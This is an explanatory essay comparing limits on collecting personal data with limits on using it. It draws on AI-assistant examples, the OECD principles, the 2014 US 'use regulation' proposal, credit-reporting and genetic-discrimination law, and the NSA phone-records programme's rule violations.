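# Regulating what AI systems collect or what they do with it

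## Limits on taking data in and limits on using it

AI systems draw on large amounts of information about people. Developers train models on text and images from the web, companies connect assistants to their customer records, and many assistants store notes about their users. A data store is any body of data that a system can draw on, such as a training set, a database, a chat log or an assistant's memory.

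Two kinds of rule can protect people whose data end up in AI systems. Acquisition rules limit which data anyone may collect, buy, copy or read into a system, while use rules limit what anyone may do with data the system already holds. Governments and companies have tried both, and they disagree over whether limits on use can replace limits on acquisition.

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to arrange a meeting with three colleagues, and she can give it either her calendar alone or her calendar and ten years of email. Under an acquisition rule, the assistant reads only the calendar, while under a use rule it reads everything but may reveal only her free times. Her colleagues usually can't tell the difference, because either way they are offered times such as Tuesday at three or Thursday morning. The assistant with access to the email may do the job better, because it can find a message in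 which a colleague mentioned that he no longer works on Tuesdays.

### The same meeting when something goes wrong

Suppose an intruder copies everything the assistant holds. The calendar shows where the user will be and whom she meets, and the mailbox adds ten years of correspondence about money, illness and family, much of it from other people. The assistant's promise to reveal only her free times does not stop the intruder from reading all of this. The *Guidelines on the Protection of Privacy and Transborder Flows of Personal Data* (1980), issued by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, note that it may be necessary to erase data that no longer serve a purpose, because holders can lose control of data that have ceased to interest them, and theft or unauthorised copying may follow. The acquisition rule keeps the assistant from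 holding a second copy of the emails, but a thief can still steal the originals from the mail provider.

Similarly, a company that holds a user's mailbox may have to hand it over if a court demands it, whatever the company promised about use. If its assistant has read only the calendar, the company has only the calendar to hand over. Paragraph 10 of the OECD's principles includes this exception, ruling out the use of data for new purposes except with the person's consent or "by the authority of law".

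The company might also decide a year later to train models on its customers' mail. Under the use rule it needs only a new policy because it already has the mail, but under the acquisition rule it must first ask each user for the mailbox, which alerts them that something has changed. In *The Concerted Effort to Remove Data Collection Restrictions*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2014) guessed that companies worried more about limits on collection than about limits on use because they expected to loosen a use limit slowly once they had the data. But a use rule set by statute can be much harder to loosen than one set by a privacy policy.

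In the last case, the model mistakenly pastes a line from a private email into the invitation. An assistant that never read the email could not do this. In *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of a report on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), the UK's Information Commissioner's Office warned that an agent may misinterpret its instructions, and that thin human oversight lets the resulting harm go unnoticed for longer. A use rule that is only an instruction to the model fails whenever the model doesn't follow it. If the company instead puts a filter between the model and the outside world that passes only dates and times, the rule still holds despite many of the model's errors.

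Smaller stores are safer in all four events, but they reduce performance. Some of the organisations and experts the ICO consulted wanted users to choose an agent's access in advance and widen it as the agent proved reliable. Others favoured wide access from the start, since context helps an agent perform better. An acquisition rule also does not protect the data it lets through. The assistant has to see a calendar entry such as "oncology, 9:30" to know that the hour is taken, and only a use rule keeps the word "oncology" out of the invitation.

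### Where an AI system takes data in and where it uses them

To train a model, a developer gathers text, images or records into a training set and adjusts the model until it predicts them well. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, treats creating a training set with personal data as processing in its own right, which needs a stated purpose before any model is put to use.

After training, an operator can connect the system to databases such as a mailbox, a file server or a customer register. Operators can easily grant this standing access and then forget about it. The ICO says one sign of a poorly implemented agent is that it is connected to databases it does not need for its tasks.

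Data can also enter an AI system through its memory. A language model on its own retains nothing from one conversation to the next, so developers add a separate memory. According to *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), short-term memory covers the current task, while long-term memory can hold a running profile of the user, a record of past actions and rules the agent has worked out for itself. An organisation can store all of this in one repository and let the agent choose what it needs. It can also divide the memory by purpose, case and user, so that an agent arranging a meeting cannot reach what it learned while handling an insurance claim. Dividing the memory limits what each task can take in, even from data the organisation already holds. The AEPD also distinguishes switching memory off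 from prompting the model to disregard what it has stored. Switching it off stops new data from entering, whereas the prompt leaves the stored data in place and relies on the model to ignore them.

In live retrieval, the system searches the web or a document store at the moment of the request and adds what it finds to the text the model is working on. A search of data already held, for example by a person's name or phone number, is a query. The AEPD warns that badly prepared requests can pull in personal data unrelated to the task.

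Operators tend to overlook the logs. The AEPD calls them a "shadow memory" because a language model that serves several tasks may record the prompts and outputs of all of them, and so combine information about the same people that the organisation had kept separate. A company could switch off its assistant's memory and still have passages of the user's email in a log file, perhaps on an outside supplier's servers.

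A system can also use data in several ways. It can disclose stored data in an answer, infer information that nobody provided, take actions such as booking a room or sending a payment, and share data with other people and programs. Each operation can have its own limit. In an example from the AEPD, an agent that replies to email needs the recipient's name to send a message but not to check the draft's grammar, and it has no reason to analyse the text when sending.

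### Where the line blurs

When the meeting assistant passes the user's free times to an outside booking service, the assistant is using data and the service is acquiring them. Copying in general is both a use and an acquisition. The OECD experts counted unauthorised copying as a form of "use", and gave the example of data that move from one computer to another for an unauthorised purpose without anyone looking at them. But every copy also creates a new store that someone can steal, search or sell. The experts conceded that the distinctions between stages of processing were "somewhat artificial", and asked readers to treat the principles as a whole.

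The effect of a limit on collection depends on when data count as collected. Under a 1982 US Defense Department regulation, which the Federation of American Scientists has quoted, information counted as "collected" only once an intelligence employee had received it for use in official duties, and electronic data only after they had been processed into intelligible form. An agency could therefore intercept a telephone call and store it without having "collected" it. A staff handbook, which The Intercept (2014) reported on after a freedom-of-information lawsuit, gave this definition alongside the one in the army's own dictionary, where collection meant the gathering of information. The department changed its definition in 2016. Collection now occurs "upon receipt", as the national security law site Lawfare explained, so the protections apply from the moment the data arrive.

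An AI company that borrowed the 1982 definition could argue that it had collected only the few sentences an employee saw, even if its model had read an entire mailbox. That argument fails under the 2016 definition, because the company has received the mail before the model starts to read. An acquisition rule needs a definition like the 2016 one to cover machine reading.

Inference is harder to classify because it uses old data and produces new data in the same step. Suppose the calendar shows an appointment at the same clinic every second Monday, and the assistant concludes that the user has a chronic illness. It has obeyed the acquisition rule, but the store now contains information about her that she never supplied. California's privacy law counts such conclusions as personal information when a business draws them to build a profile. Consumers in the state may ask a business which pieces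 of information it has "collected" about them. The California Attorney General's *Opinion No. 20-303* (2022) concludes that the answer must include inferences the business generated internally, such as "married", "homeowner" or "likely voter", unless it can show that a statutory exception applies. The opinion concerns the consumer's right to know and does not forbid the business to draw the inference.

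The ICO expects AI agents to infer new personal information rapidly and at scale, including sensitive information that the original task did not require. It suggests that organisations consider technical measures to restrict this. Limiting the original data cannot prevent all such inferences, because harmless entries can be combined to reach a sensitive conclusion.

### Purpose, minimisation, retention and incidental collection

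Purpose limitation, a principle of data protection law, applies to both collection and use. Under Article 5 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), an organisation must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes", and any reuse for another purpose must be compatible with the original ones. EU law has a separate test for compatibility. A developer that states its purpose as "development of a generative AI model" has ruled out almost nothing, and the CNIL, France's data protection authority, rejects that wording as too vague. It accepts a purpose that names the type of model and the functions the developer can foresee, such as a language model that answers questions, translates and summarises.

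Data minimisation means that an organisation may collect and keep only the data it needs for its purpose. In the meeting example, this supports giving the agent access to the calendar but not the mailbox. Applying the principle to agents, the ICO says an organisation should not give an agent access to information just because it might be useful in the future. How much the principle excludes again depends on the purpose. It excludes nearly the whole mailbox if the purpose is "arrange this meeting", but very little of it if the purpose is "help the user with her work".

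Retention means keeping data after acquiring them, and a retention limit sets when the holder must delete them. If the assistant erases its copy of the mailbox once the colleagues have agreed on a time, a thief can steal the mail from that copy only before then. The deadline also depends on when the retention period starts. Under the 2016 American rules, it starts at receipt, and the Department of Defense (2016) gave its intelligence units up to five years to evaluate information they had intentionally collected about Americans before deleting whatever did not qualify for permanent retention.

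Those rules also deal separately with incidental collection, the gathering of data about people who were not the target because their data came along with the target's. A user may have agreed to let an assistant read her email, but the mailbox also holds a lot of data about her sister, her doctor and her former colleagues, who agreed to nothing. Consent therefore works badly as an acquisition rule, because the person who gives it can open up records that are mostly about other people. Commercially available information raises a similar difficulty, since anyone, including a government, can buy this data about people from a data broker without ever dealing with them.

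Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting in which people shared the information. For example, an employee can properly email his manager about his sick leave, but an assistant that handles both the manager's email and meeting invitations should not mention the leave in an invitation.

### The OECD principles of 1980

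The OECD guidelines, which member governments adopted on 23 September 1980, contain eight principles that cover the whole life of the data. Paragraph 7 calls for limits on collecting personal data and for obtaining them lawfully and fairly. Under paragraph 9, the collector must specify the purpose by the time of collection, and paragraph 10 limits later use to that purpose or a compatible one. The other principles concern data quality, security, openness, individuals' rights to see and challenge their data, and accountability.

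The collection principle is vaguer than the principles on purpose and use. The experts could not agree on any set of data that everyone regards as sensitive, so they called for limits on collection without specifying them, and left it to lawmakers to end "the indiscriminate collection of personal data". One possible limit they mentioned was to collect only the minimum necessary for the stated purpose, which later became the principle of data minimisation. The guidelines are not binding, and they allow exceptions for national security if these are few and the public knows of them.

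Countries took up such principles unevenly. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025; first published 2019) recounts that the United States set out fair information practices in the 1970s but applied them seriously only to government and credit reporting. Europe extended them to nearly all processing, public and private. When the OECD (2013) revised its guidelines, its experts noted that organisations increasingly used personal data in ways they had not anticipated when they collected it. The experts still kept all eight principles, and added to the text that readers should take them as a whole.

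Limits on collection and limits on use began as parts of one scheme, and the proposal to rely on use limits alone came later. In 2014 Schneier described what he saw as lobbying by American business for that proposal, and he named Craig Mundie of Microsoft, the World Economic Forum and the US president's council of science advisers among its advocates.

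## The 2014 proposal to regulate use instead of collection

In May 2014, *Big Data and Privacy* (2014) presented the argument for relying on use limits to the US president. The report came from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of outside scientists and business leaders. Barack Obama had ordered a review of "big data", meaning very large collections of data and the software that finds patterns in them, while the National Security Agency's phone-records programme was in the news. He asked PCAST to cover the technical side. Its nine-member working group included Craig Mundie of Microsoft and Eric Schmidt, the executive chairman of Google.

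The council advised policymakers to concentrate on what people do with big data, and to give less attention to how they gather and analyse it. It defined a use as an event that can harm someone, such as an insurer rejecting an applicant because a program predicts that she will fall ill. It thought governments could enforce limits on collection and retention only through "severe and economically damaging measures". Such limits might work, it thought, in clearly private settings such as health care, if people could give meaningful consent. It also accepted that a few kinds of material, such as child pornography, are illegal even to possess.

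Under the council's definitions, analysis is neither collection nor use. If a supermarket's software infers from a woman's shopping that she is pregnant, the council would regulate nothing until someone acted on the inference, for example by passing it to her employer. The council considered regulating the point at which software ties a result to a particular person, but judged it most feasible to regulate later, at the point of use.

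To enforce use rules, a company would tag its data with who may use it and for what. Software would check the tag before opening the data, work out a new tag for any result, and log each access for auditors. The tags would have to resist tampering and stay attached when someone copied the data. US intelligence agencies already had systems that did this for files, and the council thought they could spread within five years if customers wanted them. It added that technical measures would achieve little without legal penalties.

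### Three other versions of the proposal

Mundie had published his own version in *Foreign Affairs* that spring. He proposed enclosing all personal data in a "wrapper" that contained the rules for their use. A program would need permission to open the wrapper, and regulators would audit the programs that opened it. He modelled this on the software that lets a film from Apple's store play only on computers the buyer has authorised. He also wanted criminal penalties, because a company might treat even a large fine as a cost of doing business.

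The comparison with films is imperfect because a film studio wants its locks to work, whereas a company that holds personal data often profits from opening them. Mundie's scheme would therefore need a powerful regulator, so it is not a plan for light regulation.

Microsoft also sponsored the meetings that led to a second version. *Data Protection Principles for the 21st Century* (Cate, Cullen and Mayer-Schönberger, 2014) rewrites the OECD principles of 1980. Fred Cate and Viktor Mayer-Schönberger are academics, and Peter Cullen worked for Microsoft. Their draft drops the general call for limits on collection and forbids only collection that is illegal, deceptive or hidden in ways people would not reasonably expect. For each use, the holder of the data weighs the likely benefits against the likely harms, taking into account the safeguards in place. The draft permits uses that do little or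 no harm, prohibits those likely to cause significant harm such as physical injury, and requires suitable protections for the rest. It does not count the "rational and reasonable impact" of accurate data as harm, so a borrower charged a higher interest rate because of an accurate record of missed payments would not count as harmed.

Unlike the council, Cate and colleagues count inferring new personal data as a use. Under their proposal, the supermarket would have to weigh harms and benefits before its software guessed that a customer was pregnant. Both groups therefore recommended "use regulation" but meant different things by it. Helen Nissenbaum made a similar complaint in the abstract of her 2016 University of Pennsylvania talk, *Must Privacy Give Way to Use Regulation?* She wrote that the argument for use regulation rested on ambiguities in its key terms and fitted the information industry's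 business model suspiciously well.

Benjamin Wittes and Wells Bennett of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, wanted to replace the idea of privacy with something narrower. In *Databuse and a Trusteeship Model of Consumer Protection*, Wittes and Bennett (2014) defined "databuse" as the malicious, careless or unjustified collection, handling or use of someone's data against her interests and without her knowing consent. They compared a company such as Facebook to a trustee, who must keep the data secure, be honest about what happens to them, and not use them against the user. The company could still profit from practices that benefited the user or at least did not harm her, and would be penalized only when it gained at her expense. They set aside data brokers, which fit the trustee model badly because the people in their files never entrusted them with anything.

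The 2014 proposal relies on four claims: consent notices fail, nobody can foresee what data will be worth, collection happens everywhere, and harm comes from use.

### The failure of consent notices

Critics of collection limits have good reasons to doubt privacy notices. A 2008 study by Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated that the average reader would need 244 hours a year to read the privacy policies of the websites she visited. Susan Landau, a computer scientist who cites the study in *Science* (2015), added that notices make little sense when sensors gather many tiny amounts of data. Consent is often not a real choice either, because a company can get nearly everyone to agree by making agreement a condition of the service. Cate and colleagues also noticed that because a notice limits what a company may do later, companies write notices so broad that the limit disappears.

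Chris Hoofnagle, a law professor at Berkeley, replied in an essay, which Schneier recommended to his readers. He argued that the companies that wanted people to share more data had written the unreadable notices themselves, which may be true but doesn't make people more likely to read them.

A limit on collection does not have to depend on consent. One of Mundie's examples of meaningless consent was a flashlight app that asked users for their location, which most granted by reflex, and then sold it to marketing companies. But a law could forbid flashlight apps to collect location data, since they do not need it, and nobody would have to read a notice or click a button. The council's own report calls this "over-collection" and says that people can, in principle, recognise it when it happens. The failure of notices is a reason to stop relying on consent, but lawmakers could replace it with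 limits on either collection or use.

Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity offers a way to write collection rules without asking each person. It describes a flow of information by five features: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type it is, and the terms on which it passes. The terms might be that the recipient must keep it confidential, that the law requires its disclosure, or that someone has paid for it. Changing any of these features can make a proper flow improper. For example, a patient may tell her doctor about her depression in confidence, and the doctor may tell a specialist on the same terms. If the doctor tells the patient's employer, that flow violates the norms of medicine even if the employer never acts on the information.

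PCAST cited Nissenbaum's book to support its focus on use, because she had written that context and social norms help decide which uses are acceptable. She rejected the council's conclusion, and in *Deregulating Collection* (Nissenbaum, 2017) she called the idea that big data requires an exemption from collection rules "big data exceptionalism". Under her theory, collection is itself a flow of information and has to fit the norms of its setting like any other flow.

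The theory helps less where no settled norms exist. People have had very little time to agree on what a doorbell camera may record, compared with the centuries they have had to work out what a doctor may repeat. In such cases Nissenbaum asks whether the new flow of information serves the purposes of the setting, and people can disagree about that as much as about harm.

### The unknown value of data

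The council argued that nobody can know in advance what a large collection of data will reveal, because a discovery may depend on combining it with other data or on an algorithm that no one has invented yet. A company that collects only what it currently needs might therefore prevent later discoveries. Mundie's example was a 2011 study at Kaiser Permanente, an American health-care company, which used existing medical records to link autism in children to their mothers' use of antidepressants during pregnancy. Later research attributed much or all of that link to other differences between the mothers. One of the later studies also relied on a large store of existing records, Swedish registers covering about 1.6 million births.

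Mundie's example has less to do with collection than he thought. Doctors had recorded those prescriptions and diagnoses to treat patients, so a rule limiting collection to what treatment required would have allowed them to do so. The researchers needed permission to reuse the records, which is a question of purpose limitation. Someone could favour looser rules on research with medical records and still want to stop a flashlight app from collecting locations.

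Other promised benefits were smaller than they looked. Cate and colleagues mentioned maps of flu outbreaks drawn from internet searches. In *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), David Lazer and colleagues recounted that in early 2013 Google's flu-tracking system had predicted more than twice the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness that US health authorities counted. The law professor Paul Ohm argued that many of big data's touted benefits were less significant than its supporters believed. Jules Polonetsky and Omer Tene quoted him in a collection of essays from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, and partly agreed. They proposed that anyone weighing benefits against privacy should ask who receives the benefits and discount any that are uncertain.

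Some scholars still think the law undervalues these benefits. In *At What Cost?*, Ben-Shahar argues that privacy rules block uses of data that have enormous social value, and that lawmakers rarely ask how much value is lost. He would regulate harmful data practices much as governments regulate pollution.

Uncertainty about the future also makes use rules harder to write, because nobody can list the harmful uses in advance without knowing what data will reveal. The council came close to conceding this when, comparing privacy with computer security, it called assurances about privacy "much more precarious" because future programs will have access to data and algorithms that nobody has yet imagined. Supporters can answer that a use rule does not need a complete list, because a regulator can judge each use when someone proposes it. The regulator would then have far better information than a legislator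 had when the data were collected, which is a real advantage if the regulator finds out about the use.

### Sensors and software everywhere

The council distinguished "born digital" data, such as an email, from "born analog" data, which a sensor picks up from the physical world. A program that collects too many born-digital data can usually collect fewer, but a camera cannot easily limit what it records. A home alarm with a standard phone camera will film a visitor's face and clothes and the street behind him, even if it only needs to detect movement. When data arrive, it may also be impossible to tell which are sensitive, because the sensitive fact emerges only when someone combines them with another source.

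The council also doubted that removing names or deleting data would protect people. It cited a study by Latanya Sweeney and colleagues of volunteers who had published their genetic profiles without names. The researchers matched postcodes, birth dates and sex with public voter rolls, and searched attached files for names. When they could propose a name for a profile, it was correct 84 to 97 per cent of the time. Deletion is uncertain too, since companies keep copies in many places. The council concluded that policymakers should treat data, once created, as permanent.

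Hoofnagle replied that technologists had designed systems to make privacy impossible and then called it "pragmatic" to accept their own solution. He had a point about many consumer products, since a manufacturer chooses whether to put a microphone in a television. His argument is harder to apply to a street camera, which will film passers-by however carefully someone designs it, though a rule can still limit what footage is kept. The council objected that brief storage is no guarantee of safety, because the thieves who robbed the retailer Target in 2013 took card PINs that had existed in unencrypted form only for a moment. But the thieves had to be inside the system at that moment, whereas they could have taken ten years of PINs in a single visit if Target had stored them unencrypted.

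Use rules do have the clear advantage of applying to existing data as well as new data. Companies and governments already hold vast amounts of data, and a new limit on collection doesn't affect that data unless it also requires deletion.

### Harm without use

Mundie wrote that data stay inert until a program uses them, and that without use there is no misuse. Wittes and Bennett argued that people object strongly only when a use of their data hurts them. As evidence, they cited shoppers who let merchants track their purchases in return for a small discount, and people who let email providers scan their messages to choose advertisements. But people can object only to what they know about, and a shopper who takes the discount has usually not seen the profile that the merchant builds from her purchases.

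The main practical difficulty with use rules is that outsiders often can't see how a company uses data. Someone with the right skills can watch an app send a user's location to a server, but can't see what the server does with it. A rejected job applicant rarely learns which piece of information counted against her. The council said analysis would be hard to regulate partly because it lacks "external visibility," but many uses are just as hard to see. Mundie and the council both proposed audits and access logs, which can help, though the company that might break the rule also runs the logs. An outside auditor can't use them to show that a company departed from its purpose if the company never stated one. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario objected that removing purpose and use limits would make companies less accountable.

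As Schneier warned, whoever holds the data may also change the rule. A critic writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, complained that Mayer-Schönberger's approach would let each company decide which new uses were acceptable. Cate and colleagues addressed this in their draft by asking each country to determine, in a transparent process, how to evaluate harms and which uses to prohibit. A company could not rewrite such a list alone, but it could lobby to change it, and it would already have the data.

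Thieves ignore use rules, so the council proposed strengthening security and making companies liable for the harm their data causes, including data in old archives. It expected a sensible company to respond by protecting its data better or holding less of it. If so, a strict use rule would reduce collection indirectly. Liability works only if courts can trace a fraud to a specific breach, and victims whose details have leaked from several companies will struggle to prove which leak was responsible.

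Being recorded may change how people behave even if nobody looks at the record. Justin Brookman and G. S. Hans, in another essay in the Future of Privacy Forum collection, called surveillance a privacy harm in its own right. Jonathon Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, studied views of 48 terrorism-related Wikipedia articles and found a sudden drop after news of the US surveillance programmes broke in June 2013. The timing suggests that readers were afraid of being watched, though the study cannot rule out every other cause. It also doesn't show whether a use rule would have reassured them. They might have kept reading if they had trusted the government to ignore harmless curiosity, but they had just learned that it had kept the programmes secret.

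Nissenbaum's deepest objection, which she made in a 2016 lecture, concerns power. She drew on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that a person is unfree if someone else can interfere in her life at will, even if he never does. Schneier (2016) endorsed the argument in *Helen Nissenbaum on Regulating Data Collection and Use*. For example, if an employer stores all his workers' private messages but never opens them, the workers have suffered no harmful use, but they depend on his restraint and will probably be careful not to annoy him. Pettit does not, however, count power as domination if it answers to the people under it. If the law forbade the employer to open the messages and the workers could enforce it, he would have much less power over them. A company's privacy policy doesn't give this protection, because the company can withdraw it.

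The legal scholar Daniel Solove later defended regulation by harm and risk in a form that meets several of these objections. In *Data Is What Data Does* (2024), he criticised laws that give extra protection to "sensitive" categories such as health or religion. Since software can infer these facts from ordinary data, such as purchases or locations, nearly all personal data can become sensitive, and the categories no longer separate dangerous data from harmless. Solove would instead make protection proportionate to harm and risk. He agrees with the council that much depends on what people do with data, but he applies the test of harm and risk to collection and transfer as well as use. A regulator could therefore forbid a company to gather data because a thief might steal them. This approach is more complex to apply, because a regulator can check fairly quickly whether a file contains a diagnosis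 but has to investigate to find out how much danger the file creates.

### The Fair Credit Reporting Act

The United States had regulated one industry, credit reporting, mainly by how its data is used since 1970. Credit bureaus collect records of people's loans, card balances and missed payments from lenders, usually without asking the people concerned. The Fair Credit Reporting Act does little to stop them from building these files, but it limits who may see a report and why. A bureau may give a report to a lender, insurer or landlord considering the person's application, or to an employer who has the person's written permission, but not to a neighbour who is merely curious.

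The Act also addresses the problem that people cannot see how others use their data. A lender that refuses an applicant because of a credit report must tell her so and name the bureau, and she can then get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors. The bureau generally has 30 days to investigate. It must leave most negative information out of reports after seven years, but it may keep that information.

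The Federal Trade Commission (2012) gave Congress evidence of how well this works, from a study of 1,001 people who had checked their reports from the three national bureaus with expert help. About 26 per cent found at least one error that might matter to their credit. Four out of five of those who filed disputes got their reports changed in some way, and 13 per cent of all participants saw a credit score change as a result. About 5 per cent had errors serious enough that they might have paid more for a loan or insurance. The commission later questioned 121 participants whose disputes had not been fully resolved in their favour, and reported in 2015 that 84 of them still believed their files contained mistakes.

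Complaints about the three companies continued. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, another federal regulator, received more than 700,000 between January 2020 and September 2021, over half of all the complaints it received. In 2022 it found that the companies had reported giving relief in fewer than 2 per cent of the 2021 complaints it examined, down from nearly 25 per cent in 2019. The companies blamed many of the complaints on credit-repair firms that file disputes in bulk.

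These errors do not prove that limits on collection would have worked better. Lenders need to know whether applicants repay their debts, and with less information in the files they might have made worse decisions. The problem is more that lenders pay the bureaus, while the people in the files cannot take their records elsewhere. The Act gives these people rights to see and correct their files, and judging by the commission's figures, those who use these rights often succeed. But someone who never checks her report may never learn of a mistake that raised her interest rate.

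The Act also depends on companies admitting that it applies to them. The website Spokeo assembled profiles from social media and other sources and marketed them to recruiters. In 2010 it changed its terms to say that it was not a credit bureau and that customers must not use its profiles for purposes the Act covers. The Federal Trade Commission alleged that Spokeo did nothing to make recruiters comply, and the company paid $800,000 in 2012 to settle. Spokeo could go on collecting the profiles, because they were not themselves the offence.

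Limiting data use to permitted purposes did not stop hackers from breaking into Equifax, one of the three national bureaus, in 2017. They took data on about 147 million people, including names, birth dates and Social Security numbers. Most of the victims had never chosen to deal with Equifax.

### The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act

PCAST cited the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 as an example of a law against harmful uses, because it prohibits job discrimination on the basis of DNA. But the Act bars employers with at least 15 workers from requesting, requiring or buying genetic information, as well as from using it in decisions about hiring, pay or dismissal. Genetic information includes family medical history, so a manager may not ask an applicant whether her father had Huntington's disease.

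Unlike the ban on use, the ban on acquisition has several exceptions. An employer does not break the law if a manager overhears a worker talking about her mother's cancer, or reads about it in a newspaper. Some voluntary wellness programmes may also collect genetic information. Congress thus accepted that employers would learn some of this information by accident, and relied on the ban on use to protect workers when they did. The Act also restricts both acquisition and use in health insurance, but it does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance.

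Hoofnagle's argument for collection bans fits the workplace well. According to a summary by the IAPP, he called such bans powerful tools for keeping certain knowledge out of an institution's decisions. A manager who knows that an applicant may develop Huntington's disease can reject her and give another reason, or be influenced without realising it. Neither can happen if he never finds out. The ban also does employers little harm, since they seldom need genetic information to judge whether someone can do a job. Lenders could not accept a similar ban on repayment records, because those are the information they most need.

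The first case under the Act to reach a jury concerned only the acquisition of genetic information. Starting in 2012, someone repeatedly left faeces in a grocery warehouse that Atlas Logistics ran near Atlanta. The company asked two workers, Jack Lowe and Dennis Reynolds, for cheek swabs, and a laboratory compared their DNA with DNA from the faeces. Neither man matched and both kept their jobs, but they sued the company.

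Atlas argued in *Lowe v. Atlas Logistics* (2015) that the Act covers only tests that reveal a person's risk of disease, which this comparison did not do. Judge Amy Totenberg rejected this because the Act's definition of a genetic test has no such limit, and she ruled that Atlas had broken the law by requesting the information. The jury therefore had to decide only the damages, and it awarded the two men $475,000 in compensation and $1.75 million in punitive damages. Federal law caps such awards at $300,000 per person even against the largest employers, so the men could collect only part of this.

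## The NSA phone-records programme

Between 2006 and 2015, the US National Security Agency (NSA) relied on rules about use to protect a database of Americans' phone records. Phone companies sent the agency new records every day, and a secret court limited how NSA analysts could search them. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, an archive of court cases, the programme began on the president's authority alone after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the government first asked the court to approve it in 2006. The public learned of it in June 2013, when The Guardian published a court order leaked by Edward Snowden, a former government contractor.

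### One database and a rule about searches

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which normally hears only the government's side, based its orders on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, a provision that let the FBI obtain business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, or PCLOB (2014), a federal agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes, the orders required certain companies to hand over virtually all their call records, most of them for calls within the United States. The court renewed the orders about every 90 days. Each record gave the two phone numbers and the date, time and length of the call. The records did not include names or what anyone said, though the government could look up the names in a reverse directory or demand them from the company. In February 2014, officials told The Washington Post that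 the NSA was by then collecting less than 30 per cent of American call records because it had not kept up with the shift to mobile phones.

The programme had one useful limit on what it collected. Before sending the records, the companies removed the data showing which tower a mobile phone had connected to. Analysts therefore couldn't use the database to follow a phone from tower to tower, even by mistake.

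Otherwise, the protection came from a rule about searches. An analyst could start only from an approved "seed", usually a phone number. To approve it, one of 22 designated officials had to find a reasonable suspicion, based on specific facts, that it was associated with a listed terrorist organisation. For example, an official could approve a number if intelligence reports showed that a man had emailed a known suspect to further a terrorist plot, and other reports showed that he was believed to use that number. Approval lasted a year, or six months if the user was probably American. The NSA designed its software to block searches from unapproved numbers, and it had to delete records after five years unless they had appeared in a search.

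The court had also relied on these rules when it allowed the NSA to have the records at all. In the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009) of 2 March, Judge Reggie Walton wrote that nearly all the records concerned people who were not under investigation, and that the government could not otherwise have lawfully gathered Americans' records in bulk. This would ordinarily be enough to refuse the request, he wrote, but the court had approved it because officials swore that the records were vital to national security and promised to restrict access to them.

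### How far one search could spread

A search returned much more than the suspect's own calls. It moved in steps, or "hops", from the seed number to the numbers in contact with it, then to those numbers' contacts, and then to the contacts of those contacts.

In PCLOB's example, every number has 75 new contacts. The seed leads to 75 numbers in the first step and 75 × 75 = 5,625 more in the second, so an analyst reaches 5,700 numbers within two steps. The third step adds 75 × 5,625 = 421,875, for a total of 427,575. In practice, friends share many contacts, which lowers the count, while a busy taxi firm's number would raise it. The NSA could remove such high-volume numbers from the database.

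The suspicion standard applied only to the seed. Someone two steps away might only have called the same dentist as a suspect, yet the analyst could see that person's complete call records.

In 2012 the court also let the NSA run these searches automatically for every approved seed and keep the results in a separate database, the "corporate store". Most of the use rules stopped applying to a record once it appeared in a single search. Analysts could search the store for any valid foreign-intelligence purpose, including with numbers under no suspicion, and the court's orders did not require the agency to log these searches. The five-year deadline no longer applied to the stored records either. Based on the nearly 300 seeds the NSA used in 2012, PCLOB estimated that the store would contain records involving over 120 million phone numbers. This estimate ignores overlap between searches, so the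 true figure was probably much lower.

### The violations disclosed in 2009

The NSA had been breaking the search rule since the court first approved the programme. It kept an "alert list" of phone numbers that interested its counterterrorism analysts, and every day software compared the list with the newly arrived records. The court allowed such searches only for approved numbers. On 15 January 2009 the list contained 17,835 numbers, of which the NSA had approved 1,935, or about 11 per cent.

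When the program found a match, analysts still needed approval before they could investigate the number further in the phone records. Some NSA staff apparently thought this was enough, because they read the court's restrictions as covering only "archived" data, and the new records had not yet reached the archive. Walton wrote that this interpretation "strains credulity". The NSA decided when to archive the records, so it could have avoided the rule by searching them before archiving them.

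The court did not know this because the NSA had told it in August 2006 that every foreign number on the list met the standard, and had repeated similar descriptions in later reports. The lawyer who drafted the first report had asked colleagues to make sure everything in it was "absolutely true", but nobody corrected the error. In the Department of Justice's *Memorandum of the United States in Response to the Court's Order* (2009), the government admitted that the descriptions were inaccurate.

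Analysts also broke the rule in manual searches. During five days in April 2008, 31 of them unknowingly searched the phone records, using 2,373 foreign numbers that nobody had checked against the standard. The NSA suspended their access, retrained them and changed its software so that analysts had to switch on access to the phone records deliberately. One analyst then failed to install the new version and searched using five unapproved numbers. Two others used 280 more between December 2008 and January 2009, apparently with the new software installed. In February 2009 the agency discovered that another of its tools had been searching the records using unapproved numbers since May 2006.

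Walton concluded that the NSA had broken the rules so often and so systematically that this safeguard had "never functioned effectively". The latest technical fix did not reassure him, because earlier fixes had failed and the agency was still working out how its own systems used the data.

He nevertheless let the NSA keep collecting the records, even though the court had accepted the collection because of the search rule, which had turned out not to work. Until the agency regained the court's confidence, it needed the court's permission, case by case, to search the records for intelligence, except to meet an imminent threat to someone's life. The court lifted these restrictions in September 2009, after the agency had reviewed its systems.

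### Abuse and misunderstanding

None of the violations Walton described involved an analyst spying on someone for private reasons, though such abuse did happen elsewhere in the agency. In September 2013 the NSA's inspector general told Senator Charles Grassley of 12 confirmed cases since 2003 in which people had intentionally misused its surveillance powers, several of them to look up partners or former partners. The threat of dismissal may deter deliberate misuse, but it can't stop violations by analysts who don't know they are searching a restricted database.

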